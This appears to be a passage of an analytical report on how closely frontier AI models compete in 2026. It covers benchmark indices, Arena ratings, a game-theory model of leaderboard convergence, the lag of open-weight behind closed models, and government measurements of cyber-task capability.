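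Epoch AI set the index's arbitrary scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. When the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still holds, a model with a two-point lead can handle tasks about a third longer.

At the end of May 2026, models from three companies had similar scores from Epoch AI: 158.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 158.3 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 155.1 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's stronger version, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 161.3. Each score has an uncertainty interval, the range of values that fit the model's results reasonably well. The interval is 156.4 to 165.9 for GPT-5.5 and 154.6 to 165.9 for Opus 4.8, so the scores are too imprecise to establish whether one of these two models is better or they are equal.

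One model's lead over another can be clear even when their intervals overlap. The intervals for recent models nearly all extend about three points below the score and seven or eight above it. This suggests that part of the uncertainty is about the scale itself and would shift every model's score together. The right test of a lead is an interval for the difference between the two scores, which could be narrower than the interval for either score.

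The leading models' scores on the index were still close in September. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on mathematics, meaning that its mathematics results are what Epoch AI would expect from a model with a general score of 170. But on software engineering, which many customers buy these models for, it scored 164, three points behind Fable 5.1, despite leading it by two points overall.

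The choice of benchmarks can also change which model leads overall. In the same month, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored GPT-6 Astra five points below Fable 5.1 on a rival index that uses a different scale.

### How long leads last

GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. The longest lead since then was 98 days, held by OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from Claude 3 Opus to June 2026, which led for a median of about seven weeks.

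The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* offers two readings of these figures: GPT-4 was an outlier that rivals took a long time to match, and competition has become much fiercer since. A third reading is that companies now release models more often and replace their own leading models. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until OpenAI replaced it with o1, which gave the company 194 days at the top. By Epoch AI's scores, only OpenAI models led from December 2025 to June 2026: GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro.

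The table uses Epoch AI's scores to measure how quickly competitors catch up with each model that took the lead, starting with GPT-5. It compares each model only with later models from other companies.

| New leader | Release | First rival company's model to reach its score | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 |
| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | 7 October 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 42 |
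| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 70 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 84 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 23 April 2026 | None by mid-June | – |

The median of the six completed waits is nine weeks. Rivals matched one leader after another within about three months, much faster than they matched GPT-4. But the waits don't appear to be getting shorter, so the race looks close and stable, as the theory predicts for companies whose budgets grow together.

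These numbers are less precise than they look. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came within 0.3 points of GPT-5.5 Pro after 47 days, which is effectively a tie. Claude Opus 4.6 came out on the same day as GPT-5.3 Codex and scored 0.3 points lower, so the 70 days in the table could as easily be zero. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, and says some leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases. It also refits the index occasionally, which shifts old scores slightly.

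If progress speeds up, the same lag in time can mean a larger gap in capability. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, it rose by about 1.3 points a month. At that pace, a follower nine weeks behind trails the leader by nearly three points. By the rule of thumb for time horizons, the follower can handle tasks about two-thirds as long as the leader can.

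### Votes on anonymous answers

Arena, also known as LM Arena, measures something different. A visitor types a question and gets answers from two models without knowing which they are, then votes for the better answer. The site converts the votes into ratings like those of chess players. If model A's rating is R_A and model B's is R_B, the probability that A's answer wins is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

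A model with a 10-point lead is expected to win 51% of the time, rising to 64% with a 100-point lead and 76% with a 200-point lead. Only differences between scores matter, since adding 50 points to every model's score would leave the predictions unchanged.

Arena's visitors ask whatever they like, so the ratings reflect a wide range of ordinary use. But if both models can answer a question well, the vote depends on style or chance. Two models could be almost level on Arena because people rarely ask questions hard enough to separate them. A confident answer can also win votes without being correct, as it could with the crowd workers in Gudibande's 2023 experiment.

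### When competition makes models alike

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, model this kind of competition as a game. Several developers compete on several skills, such as coding and creative writing. Each decides how much to invest, and its "production function" determines what skills the investment buys. Developer i's payoff is

uᵢ = 1/(N − 1) × Σⱼ Σₖ wₖ σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ) − c(xᵢ)

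where

- N is the number of developers, and j runs over the rivals of developer i;
- θᵢₖ is developer i's level in skill k;
- wₖ is the weight of skill k in the ranking;
- σ converts a difference in skill into a probability of winning a vote;
- c(xᵢ) is the cost of developer i's total investment, xᵢ.

Raman and colleagues assume that each developer wants to win as many comparisons as possible for its money. They then look for equilibria, in which no developer could do better by changing only its own investment. If all developers have the same production function, there is an equilibrium in which they build identical models. If their production functions differ only slightly, the models can still end up nearly the same.

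Comparative advantage works against convergence. In one of the paper's examples, two developers can invest in two skills, and each is four times as productive as its rival in a different one. In one equilibrium, each invests only in the skill where it has the advantage, so their models have no skills in common.

Very different companies can still end up with similar models if the ranking favours one skill strongly enough. In another example, one skill carries 65% of the weight, and the two developers spend their money on different inputs that both mainly improve that skill. Their models end up with almost exactly the same proportions of the two skills. So whoever chooses the weights of a popular ranking has some influence over what companies build.

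The paper also asks when developers' levels converge over time. Define a developer's gap in a skill as the distance to the best model in that skill. Raman and colleagues' catch-up condition is

Σ (gap × improvement) ≥ β × Σ gap²

with both sums taken over all developers and skills, and with β greater than zero. The condition requires developers to improve most where they are furthest behind, at a rate at least proportional to the gaps. If it keeps holding, and each extra unit of investment eventually yields almost nothing, every gap shrinks to zero.

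Raman and colleagues also derive catch-up from more basic assumptions. The main one is that a developer trailing in a skill can readily improve it, however it spends its money. They acknowledge that this is restrictive, since some kinds of investment do little for some skills. Catch-up is faster when the ranking rewards improvement strongly and when the cost of investing rises slowly.

If the gap in every skill goes to zero, the models end up with the same strengths and weaknesses as well as the same overall level. Under the theorem, then, no model is a specialist in the long run, and the distinct strengths that Raman and colleagues find in the data could be temporary.

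### What the Arena data show

Raman and colleagues collected Arena ratings from March 2024 to September 2026, covering 422 models from 59 organisations. They used eight categories that had ratings throughout the period: coding, mathematics, hard prompts, instruction following, creative writing, longer queries, multi-turn conversations, and English.

The scores of the top models have moved much closer together. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's margin fell by 53% over the 10th-ranked model, 61% over the 20th and 66% over the 50th. If the margin over the 10th-ranked model had started at a hypothetical 100 points, a 53% fall would have left 47 points, and the leader's share of votes against that model would have dropped from 64% to 57%.

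Part of this fall could reflect a longer list, because when more models are ranked, the 10th tends to score closer to the leader even if the models are no better. One company can also fill several places with versions of the same model. To avoid this repetition, Raman and colleagues count developers. The number with a model within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold, and the number within 200 points rose 1.4-fold. These counts can also rise when new companies enter, but they show that users have more suppliers near the top.

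The next question is whether developers improve most where they are behind. Raman and colleagues looked at 106 occasions when one of 12 developers got a new top-rated model, and estimated

improvement = η + γ + β × gap + ε

for each category. The term η captures how much a developer usually improves in a category, γ captures how much the whole field improved in that category in that quarter, and ε is whatever remains. The estimate of β, the catch-up coefficient, is 0.48. If a developer's gap in a category is 10 points larger than one would otherwise expect, its next model improves by 4.8 points more. The standard error is 0.117, so a value anywhere between about 0.25 and 0.71 would be plausible. Ten of the 12 developers had positive coefficients. The estimate was higher for 2026 (0.85) than for 2025 (0.46).

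This doesn't mean that each new model closes half the gap to the leader, because the leader improves too. Noise in the ratings could also inflate the coefficient. If a model is rated too low by chance, its gap looks too large, and so does the improvement when a fairly rated successor arrives. Raman and colleagues corrected for this using Arena's own estimates of the noise, and the result barely changed. They also split 116,257 votes randomly into halves and compared the two sets of ratings. Noise alone produced a coefficient of about 0.10, far below 0.48, though these votes covered only a few months of 2025 and three of the eight categories.

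To compare developers' relative strengths and weaknesses, Raman and colleagues subtracted each developer's overall strength and each category's average from the ratings. Across all pairs of developers, the resulting profiles were about as similar as random shuffling would make them, so there was no sign of a single common profile. But Google's and Meta's models were both relatively strong in creative writing and long conversations and weak in coding and mathematics. OpenAI's and Anthropic's were both relatively strong in following instructions and handling longer queries and weak in English. These two companies most often compete for first place, and their profiles on Arena were similar even though their models differ on the ECI's mathematics and software scores.

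Of 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 were either above expectation in every quarter or below it in every quarter. Cohere's models, for example, always did relatively well in creative writing. The other 75 switched between the two at least once. Overall, the differences grew at first and then shrank, so developers became less specialised later in the period. This fits the theorem's long-run prediction better than it fits permanent specialisation.

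Raman and colleagues also matched the ratings to 620 days of traffic on OpenRouter, the marketplace Fradkin studied. Models within 150 points of the Arena leader handled 70% of the tokens. Usage also spread out, which they measured with the effective number of developers, or one divided by the sum of the developers' squared market shares. Four developers with equal shares give an effective number of four, but if one has 85% and the other three have 5% each, the number is about 1.4. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the effective number of developers rose 2.7-fold and the effective number of models rose 2.4-fold.

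Raman and colleagues see this as encouraging, because users may get many competitive models with distinct strengths. But they caution that the data don't show that rankings made the models converge, and the theory assumes that developers care about their win rate rather than their rank. OpenRouter carries only a small part of real usage, and some of its traffic comes from software that picks a model automatically. A difference in Arena profile also may not matter in real work.

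Models with different strengths can still make the same mistakes. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* tested models on applying companies' written policies. When models from two different companies both failed a task, they made at least one identical error 71% of the time, against a baseline of 30%. Toloka sells data and testing to AI developers, so it has an interest in finding such blind spots. But if the result holds more widely, a customer who uses a second company's model to check the first will catch fewer errors than expected.

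### Harder tests on which the leaders separate

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work. An agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good. When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%.

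By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%, partly because of better scaffolds. On the ECI, Fable 5 led the other two by less than three points. A model with a small lead on a broad index can therefore have twice the success rate on hard tasks. The two results are consistent because, when scores on a difficult test are low, a modest gain in capability lets a model complete many more tasks.

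Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 on the same test, against about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. It also reports 49.1% for Fable 5.2 on FrontierCode 2.0, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. The coding company Cognition designed FrontierCode 2.0 to judge whether a software project's maintainers would accept an AI's changes, which is a stricter standard than whether the code runs.

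Both comparisons come from the company whose model won. The freelance comparison also used GPT-6 Astra, from September, rather than GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. But Fable 5.2 beat Anthropic's Opus 5.5 by as much as it beat OpenAI's model, so a customer could find as large a difference in quality between two Anthropic models as between models from different companies.

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI grew from 9.5 points in mid-2026 to about 20 in November, but the ratio of their scores fell from 2.5 to 2. Both the gap and the ratio will shrink if the scores approach 100%, so the next few rounds will be more informative than later ones.

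GPT-6.2 Astra, which Artificial Analysis ranked second on its index in November, came first in an independent test from the same month. SemiAnalysis built the test, GDPx, from 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, law, finance and software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) reports scores of 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4% for Fable 5.2, which came second. The best model from any other company, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 10.9%.

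The gap between the top two on GDPx is about six tasks. If each task is an independent trial, chance could easily produce a difference that size, but it would rarely produce OpenAI's lead of about 17 tasks over Google. Kan and colleagues conclude that OpenAI and Anthropic are decisively ahead of everyone else on difficult work. Their numbers support this well for OpenAI and less well for Anthropic, though a task-by-task comparison could strengthen both cases.

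This barely shows up on easier tests. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) gave 17 models 21 programming tasks in Ruby on Rails, a popular framework for building websites, and ran each task three times. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 each solved 58 of 63 runs, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, solved 57 (90%). For this kind of work, the practical difference was cost. The full set cost $75 with Fable 5.1 and $120 with Opus 5.

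In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) similarly writes that Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but is worth using for difficult, complex or long tasks. The freelance projects are tasks of that kind, and the same two models were 20 points apart on them.

### Closed gaps or used-up tests

A test that separates the leaders today may not do so for long. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 and its rivals still failed most problems on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% on a revised version of that tier, which leaves later models almost no room to score higher.

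OpenAI also reported 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. EconoTimes (2026) reported in October that the foundation that runs the test recorded 99.9% for the model with a "provider adapter", but 62.7% with the foundation's standard scaffold. This 37-point gap between two scores for the same model is nearly twice Fable 5.2's lead on the Remote Labor Index.

Margins on Arena are shrinking because many models now answer ordinary users' questions well enough that voters see less difference between them. One or two companies are still well ahead on new tests of work that the best models mostly fail. The evidence for convergence is therefore strong for ordinary use and weak for the hardest tasks. For those tasks we mostly have snapshots from 2026, because older tests can no longer separate the leaders and the new ones have no long history.

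Other tests are also unable to show whether capabilities are converging, because they are too hard. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, so that standard can't be used to rank them.

Companies can also raise a model's score by training it for the test, without making it more useful. Epoch AI warns that this problem affects the ECI because the index is built from benchmark scores. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models train for benchmarks more aggressively, in which case the ECI understates how far those models trail closed ones. Developers may also publish only their flattering results. To counter this, Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and adds results from independent leaderboards,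 which report both good and bad scores.

Public rankings also leave out models that companies haven't released. Epoch AI needs results from at least four benchmarks to calculate a general score, and outsiders can't test a model they can't access. Epoch AI lists an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and an unreleased mathematics system from Google DeepMind without scores. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro officially led the ECI, and Anthropic's best public model was two months old.

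Rankings depend on when companies release their models as well as on how capable the models are, which can bias the measured gap in either direction. If the leading company holds its best model back for six months and the follower releases at once, the two may look level while the leader is half a year ahead. If the follower waits longer than the leader, the public gap will be wider than the real one.

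Safeguards have a similar effect on models that companies do release. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic gives Fable extra protections against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. On GDPx, a refusal counts as a failure. Kan and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 4 Neon did best in biology. They think this is probably because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused more of the tasks.

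## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

A developer cannot withdraw a model's weights once it has published them, and any company with enough hardware can host the model and sell access to it, within the terms of the licence. Two hosts running the same weights sell almost the same thing, so they compete mainly on price and speed. Some hosts are already large. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in the SemiAnalysis article *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that one host, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August, twice the volume OpenAI sold to developers through its API at the end of March.

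The lag between closed and open-weight models limits how long a provider can charge extra for a capability or decide who may use it. Estimates from 2026 range from about one to ten months, mostly because people measure the lag differently.

### How to measure a lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time from the first day a publicly available closed model matched or beat its score to the day its weights became public. The calculation for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has three steps.

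1. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November 2026. The model scores 337 on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which keeps the same scale over time.
2. The first closed model to reach that level was Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September.
3. The lag is the time between those dates, which is 64 days.

After that, the lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. By 3 December it was 93 days. Lags measured on release days are therefore shorter than lags averaged over all days. If open-weight models always arrived 60 days behind and a new one came out every 90 days, the lag would range from 60 to 150 days and average 105.

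The lag also depends on which start and end dates are used. K3.1 Pro was available through Moonshot's own service from 23 October, and using that date would cut its lag to 52 days.

Two models rarely have exactly the same score, so measuring the lag requires choosing which closed model to compare with. The newsletter post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) goes through the options for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July. Kimi K3's estimated ECI score was 155.5, between those of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. It was 5.3 months behind the model just below it and 4.4 months behind the model just above it. Fitting a trend line to each country's leading models and measuring the gap in time between the lines gives 6.1 months. A trend line depends less on when particular models happened to be released,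 but it can hide a sudden jump by one model.

The choice of ranking matters even more.

| Ranking | What Kimi K3 is compared with | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Closest US models above and below | 1.2–1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Fitted US trend | 2.9 |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | First closed model to reach its score | 3.1 |
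| ECI | Closest US models above and below | 4.4–5.3 |
| ECI | Fitted US trend | 6.1 |

Raschka counted the third figure from the release of the weights, and scaling01 counted the others from the announcement. For the same model, the longest lag is five times the shortest.

According to scaling01, the Intelligence Index gives 58% of its weight to agentic tasks and short coding problems, both strengths of Kimi K3. The ECI has no such hand-picked weights. On FrontierMath, Kimi K3 still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. Someone who wants a coding assistant could reasonably prefer the Intelligence Index, but it is a poor guide to whether open-weight models have caught up in general.

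All these calculations use public release dates. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, though perhaps not to the version that Anthropic later announced. The public got Fable 5, a model of about the same standard, on 9 June. Lags measured from Fable 5's release would be three and a half months longer if they were measured from 24 February instead.

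### Epoch AI's estimates

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap closed at one point in 2024, when Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B scored about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Epoch AI's next estimate, for 1 January to 28 May 2026, was an average lag of four months. The average gap was 8 ECI points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11. By the rule of thumb for time horizons, closed models could handle tasks about three times as long as open-weight models could.

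The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open-weight models are falling further behind. The interval around the earlier estimate includes four months, and Epoch AI changed its method between the two estimates. In the newer one, it took the best open-weight model available on each day and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It resampled the benchmark scores many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted the open-weight model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. This rule is generous to open-weight models. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

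A third estimate compares countries. Every model that led the ECI between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months. The lag ranged from four months to 14 months, which is how long a Chinese model took to match GPT-4.

China was seven months behind and open-weight models only three, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. One reason for the difference is that the best open-weight models in 2024 were sometimes Meta's, which are not Chinese. The two estimates also define catching up differently. In the comparison between countries, a Chinese model had to come within one point of the American one, while the October open-weight estimate accepted any difference that was not statistically significant.

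### Public and private benchmarks

In spring 2026, open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind closed ones on nine public benchmarks, whose questions developers can read, but eight to ten months behind on eight private ones.

These figures come from about 110 measurements. On most of the benchmarks, each measurement is the time from when a closed model first crosses a 5% step in score to when an open-weight model first crosses the same step. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several steps on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed some of the same ones on 20 January 2025, so each of those shared steps counts as a lag of 4.3 months. On both kinds of benchmark, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and has grown since.

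One explanation for the difference is that developers of open-weight models tune them to public tests, or don't fully remove the test questions from their training data. Another is poor hosting. To keep private questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through third-party hosts that promise not to store data. Some of these hosts introduce small errors that lower the models' scores, and testers may not notice.

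The private results may also overstate the lag because several of the benchmarks are only partly private. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath problems, and some ARC-AGI puzzles may have leaked to closed providers when testers ran those providers' models. If this raised the closed models' scores, they crossed the steps earlier than they otherwise would have.

A US government test suggests that poor hosting is less important, at least for one model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish, the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On CAISI's own set, it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI ran the model on rented hardware with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA Diamond score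 to check for errors. It also committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics, public) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond (science, public) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language, private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |

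Either tuning to public tests or saturation could produce this pattern. The best models already score close to the maximum on the two public benchmarks in the table, while the other two still leave plenty of room for a better model to score higher. A private benchmark as easy as GPQA Diamond would help distinguish the two explanations. Either way, a buyer who relies on public benchmarks will probably think an open-weight model is closer to the frontier than it is.

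### Whether the lag is shrinking

*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 22 June 2026) plotted the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since summer 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on 3 December 2026.

Dborin, who founded the AI company Doubleword, doubted this forecast and repeated the calculation for 18 of Artificial Analysis's measures. The average lag was nearly constant over the whole period, at just under five months. The lag on the coding index fell from 15 months to one or two, but on most other measures it grew moderately. An index that weights coding heavily can therefore show open-weight models catching up while they fall further behind on most other measures. The 18 measures are not independent, since they include the Intelligence Index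 and several other composites, but the contrast between coding and the rest is large.

Cloutier and colleagues object to using a single set of benchmarks for the whole period. Since a benchmark separates models only until they saturate it, each one belongs to an era, and the article distinguishes three:

- early scaling (2022–2024), with tests of school mathematics, trivia and short programming problems;
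- reasoning (2024–2025), with competition mathematics and expert-level questions;
- agentic work (since 2025), with longer tasks such as software engineering and web research.

At the start of each era, a closed model takes the lead, and other developers then work out how to catch up. OpenAI's o1-preview began the reasoning era in September 2024, and an updated version of the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 caught up 8.5 months later. Claude Opus 4.5 began the agentic era in November 2025, and Kimi K2.6 overtook it 4.8 months later. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time has halved with each era.

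Three eras are limited evidence of a trend, and the result depends on which model is chosen as the starting point. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the agentic tests, and no open-weight model beat it until GLM-5.2, six months later. Catching up with the first model of an era also doesn't mean catching up with the current leader. When Kimi K2.6 overtook Opus 4.5, Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

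The leading companies have also been releasing models faster, on average every 120 days in the reasoning era and every 51 days in the agentic era. The earlier catch-up time of 8.5 months therefore spanned about two releases, and the later one of 4.8 months spanned about three. Open-weight developers now reproduce a given advance sooner, but this doesn't show that they are closer to the current leader.

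Open-weight models may also be further behind in practice than on tests. Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the article's own agentic benchmarks, yet SemiAnalysis staff preferred Fable 5 for their daily work. Cloutier and colleagues attribute this partly to Anthropic's better tools and partly to the limits of benchmarks.

### The releases of late 2026

Before Kimi K3 came out in July, American companies and policymakers took comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's test of front-end coding (the visible part of websites and apps). Kimi K3 was much further behind on broader measures, as the table of its lags shows.

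Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came closer, scoring 55 on the Intelligence Index, as Willison (2026) reported on 23 October in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that K3.1 Pro also beat DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. For a few weeks, Dborin's straight line looked like a good forecast.

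Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 five days later. By early December, K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the Intelligence Index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). On the Progress Index, Fable 5.2 scored 368 and K3.1 Pro scored 337. By Raschka's count, the lag on 3 December, when it was supposed to reach zero, was 93 days.

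K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on that date, despite other autumn releases such as Mistral Large 4 and DeepSeek V4.1. The best American one was Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December. It scored 323, which Fable 5 had reached 175 days before Ergo's release, so the best American open-weight model was about three months behind the best Chinese one.

Raschka's release-day lags for other well-known models show no steady decline: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, and 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro in 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a gap that "resets every release cycle", as happened in the autumn. Open-weight models would have seemed almost level with closed ones in late October and well behind them in late November.

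Downloading K3.1 Pro is also much easier than running it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the weights alone would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Most people will therefore have to rent the model from a host, which must accept Moonshot's custom licence.

### Old capability spreads while the newest stays scarce

The lags above measure how long ago closed models first had the capabilities that open-weight models have now. A provider setting prices, or a defender preparing for an attack, needs to know how long open-weight models will take to match the newest closed capability. That future lag will equal the measured one if both sides improve at the same steady pace, but it will be longer if a closed model makes an unusually large jump.

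Mythos Preview may have been such a jump. In July, scaling01 put Kimi K3 about five months behind on the ECI, but projected that Chinese models would not reach Mythos Preview's estimated score until March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced the model. Using the trend for Moonshot alone, the projected lag was a little under nine months. Both projections assume that past trends continue.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and 148 days later the weights of K3.1 Pro came out with a higher score on the Progress Index. A company that needed a model of that standard in June had to buy it from one of very few providers. By November, it could choose a model that any licensed host could sell, though no open-weight model was as good as Fable 5.2.

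With a steady lag, Nicolas's argument holds: any fixed level of capability can become a commodity after some months, while the leading level never does. Mozilla estimates a lag of 4.4 months from METR's data, with the closed models' time horizon doubling every 5.5 months. The leading closed models could then always handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the leading open-weight ones, because

2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

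The lag may not stay steady. Mozilla also estimates that the horizon of open-weight models doubles faster, every 3.9 months. At those rates, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. But this projection extends a trend, as Dborin's line did, and Mozilla advocates open-source AI. On the evidence so far, the lag has shrunk a great deal for coding but has stayed roughly flat or grown on broad sets of benchmarks.

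Open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months on cyber tasks, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI has estimated a lag of four to seven months, which defenders can use to prepare. AISI has also warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

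## Government tests of cyber capability

AISI measures cyber capability with narrow tasks and cyber ranges. Each narrow task tests a single skill, such as finding a weakness in a website or working out how a program behaves without its source code. Cyber ranges are simulated computer networks on which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. AISI runs models from different providers under the same conditions, so their scores are directly comparable.

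### Narrow tasks

In a typical narrow task, the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, from a small, self-contained system. The full suite has 96 tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a subset of 70 that AISI uses for comparisons with older models. AISI sorts these 70 tasks by the experience a person would typically need to complete them.

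| Level | Typical experience needed | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little cybersecurity | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

Models have moved up these levels quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and about half by late 2025. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, AISI reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at that level.

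### Time horizons and the token limit

AISI also estimates a cyber time horizon for each model, using METR's approach with a success rate of 80%. The horizon was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from autumn 2025.

AISI has timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and AISI has few human timings for those six. If experts need only half the estimated time, measured horizons of that length are twice as long as they should be. Such an error matters less for judging convergence than for measuring the pace of progress, because it inflates every provider's horizon in the same way.

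In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or almost tripling each year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, which makes the horizon nearly six times as long each year. Leaving out any single model gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's data on software tasks give 4.2 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above the trend, and AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of faster growth.

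Without the limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI can't calculate a horizon for the newest models, because their success rate never falls to 80% within the range of task lengths in the suite. Even with the limit, the upper ends of the estimates for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are very uncertain. The suite can show that both models handle tasks of many hours, but it can't show which would fail first on longer ones.

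The token limit also affects how to interpret differences between models. GPT-5.5 fell short of Mythos Preview on only one of the six longest tasks, and when AISI removed the limit, GPT-5.5 solved that one every time too. The models therefore differed there in how many tokens they needed, and a user who could pay for more would have seen no difference in the result. AISI also found that recent models benefit most from larger token budgets, so the limit probably makes them look closer to older models than they are.

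### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on the ranges

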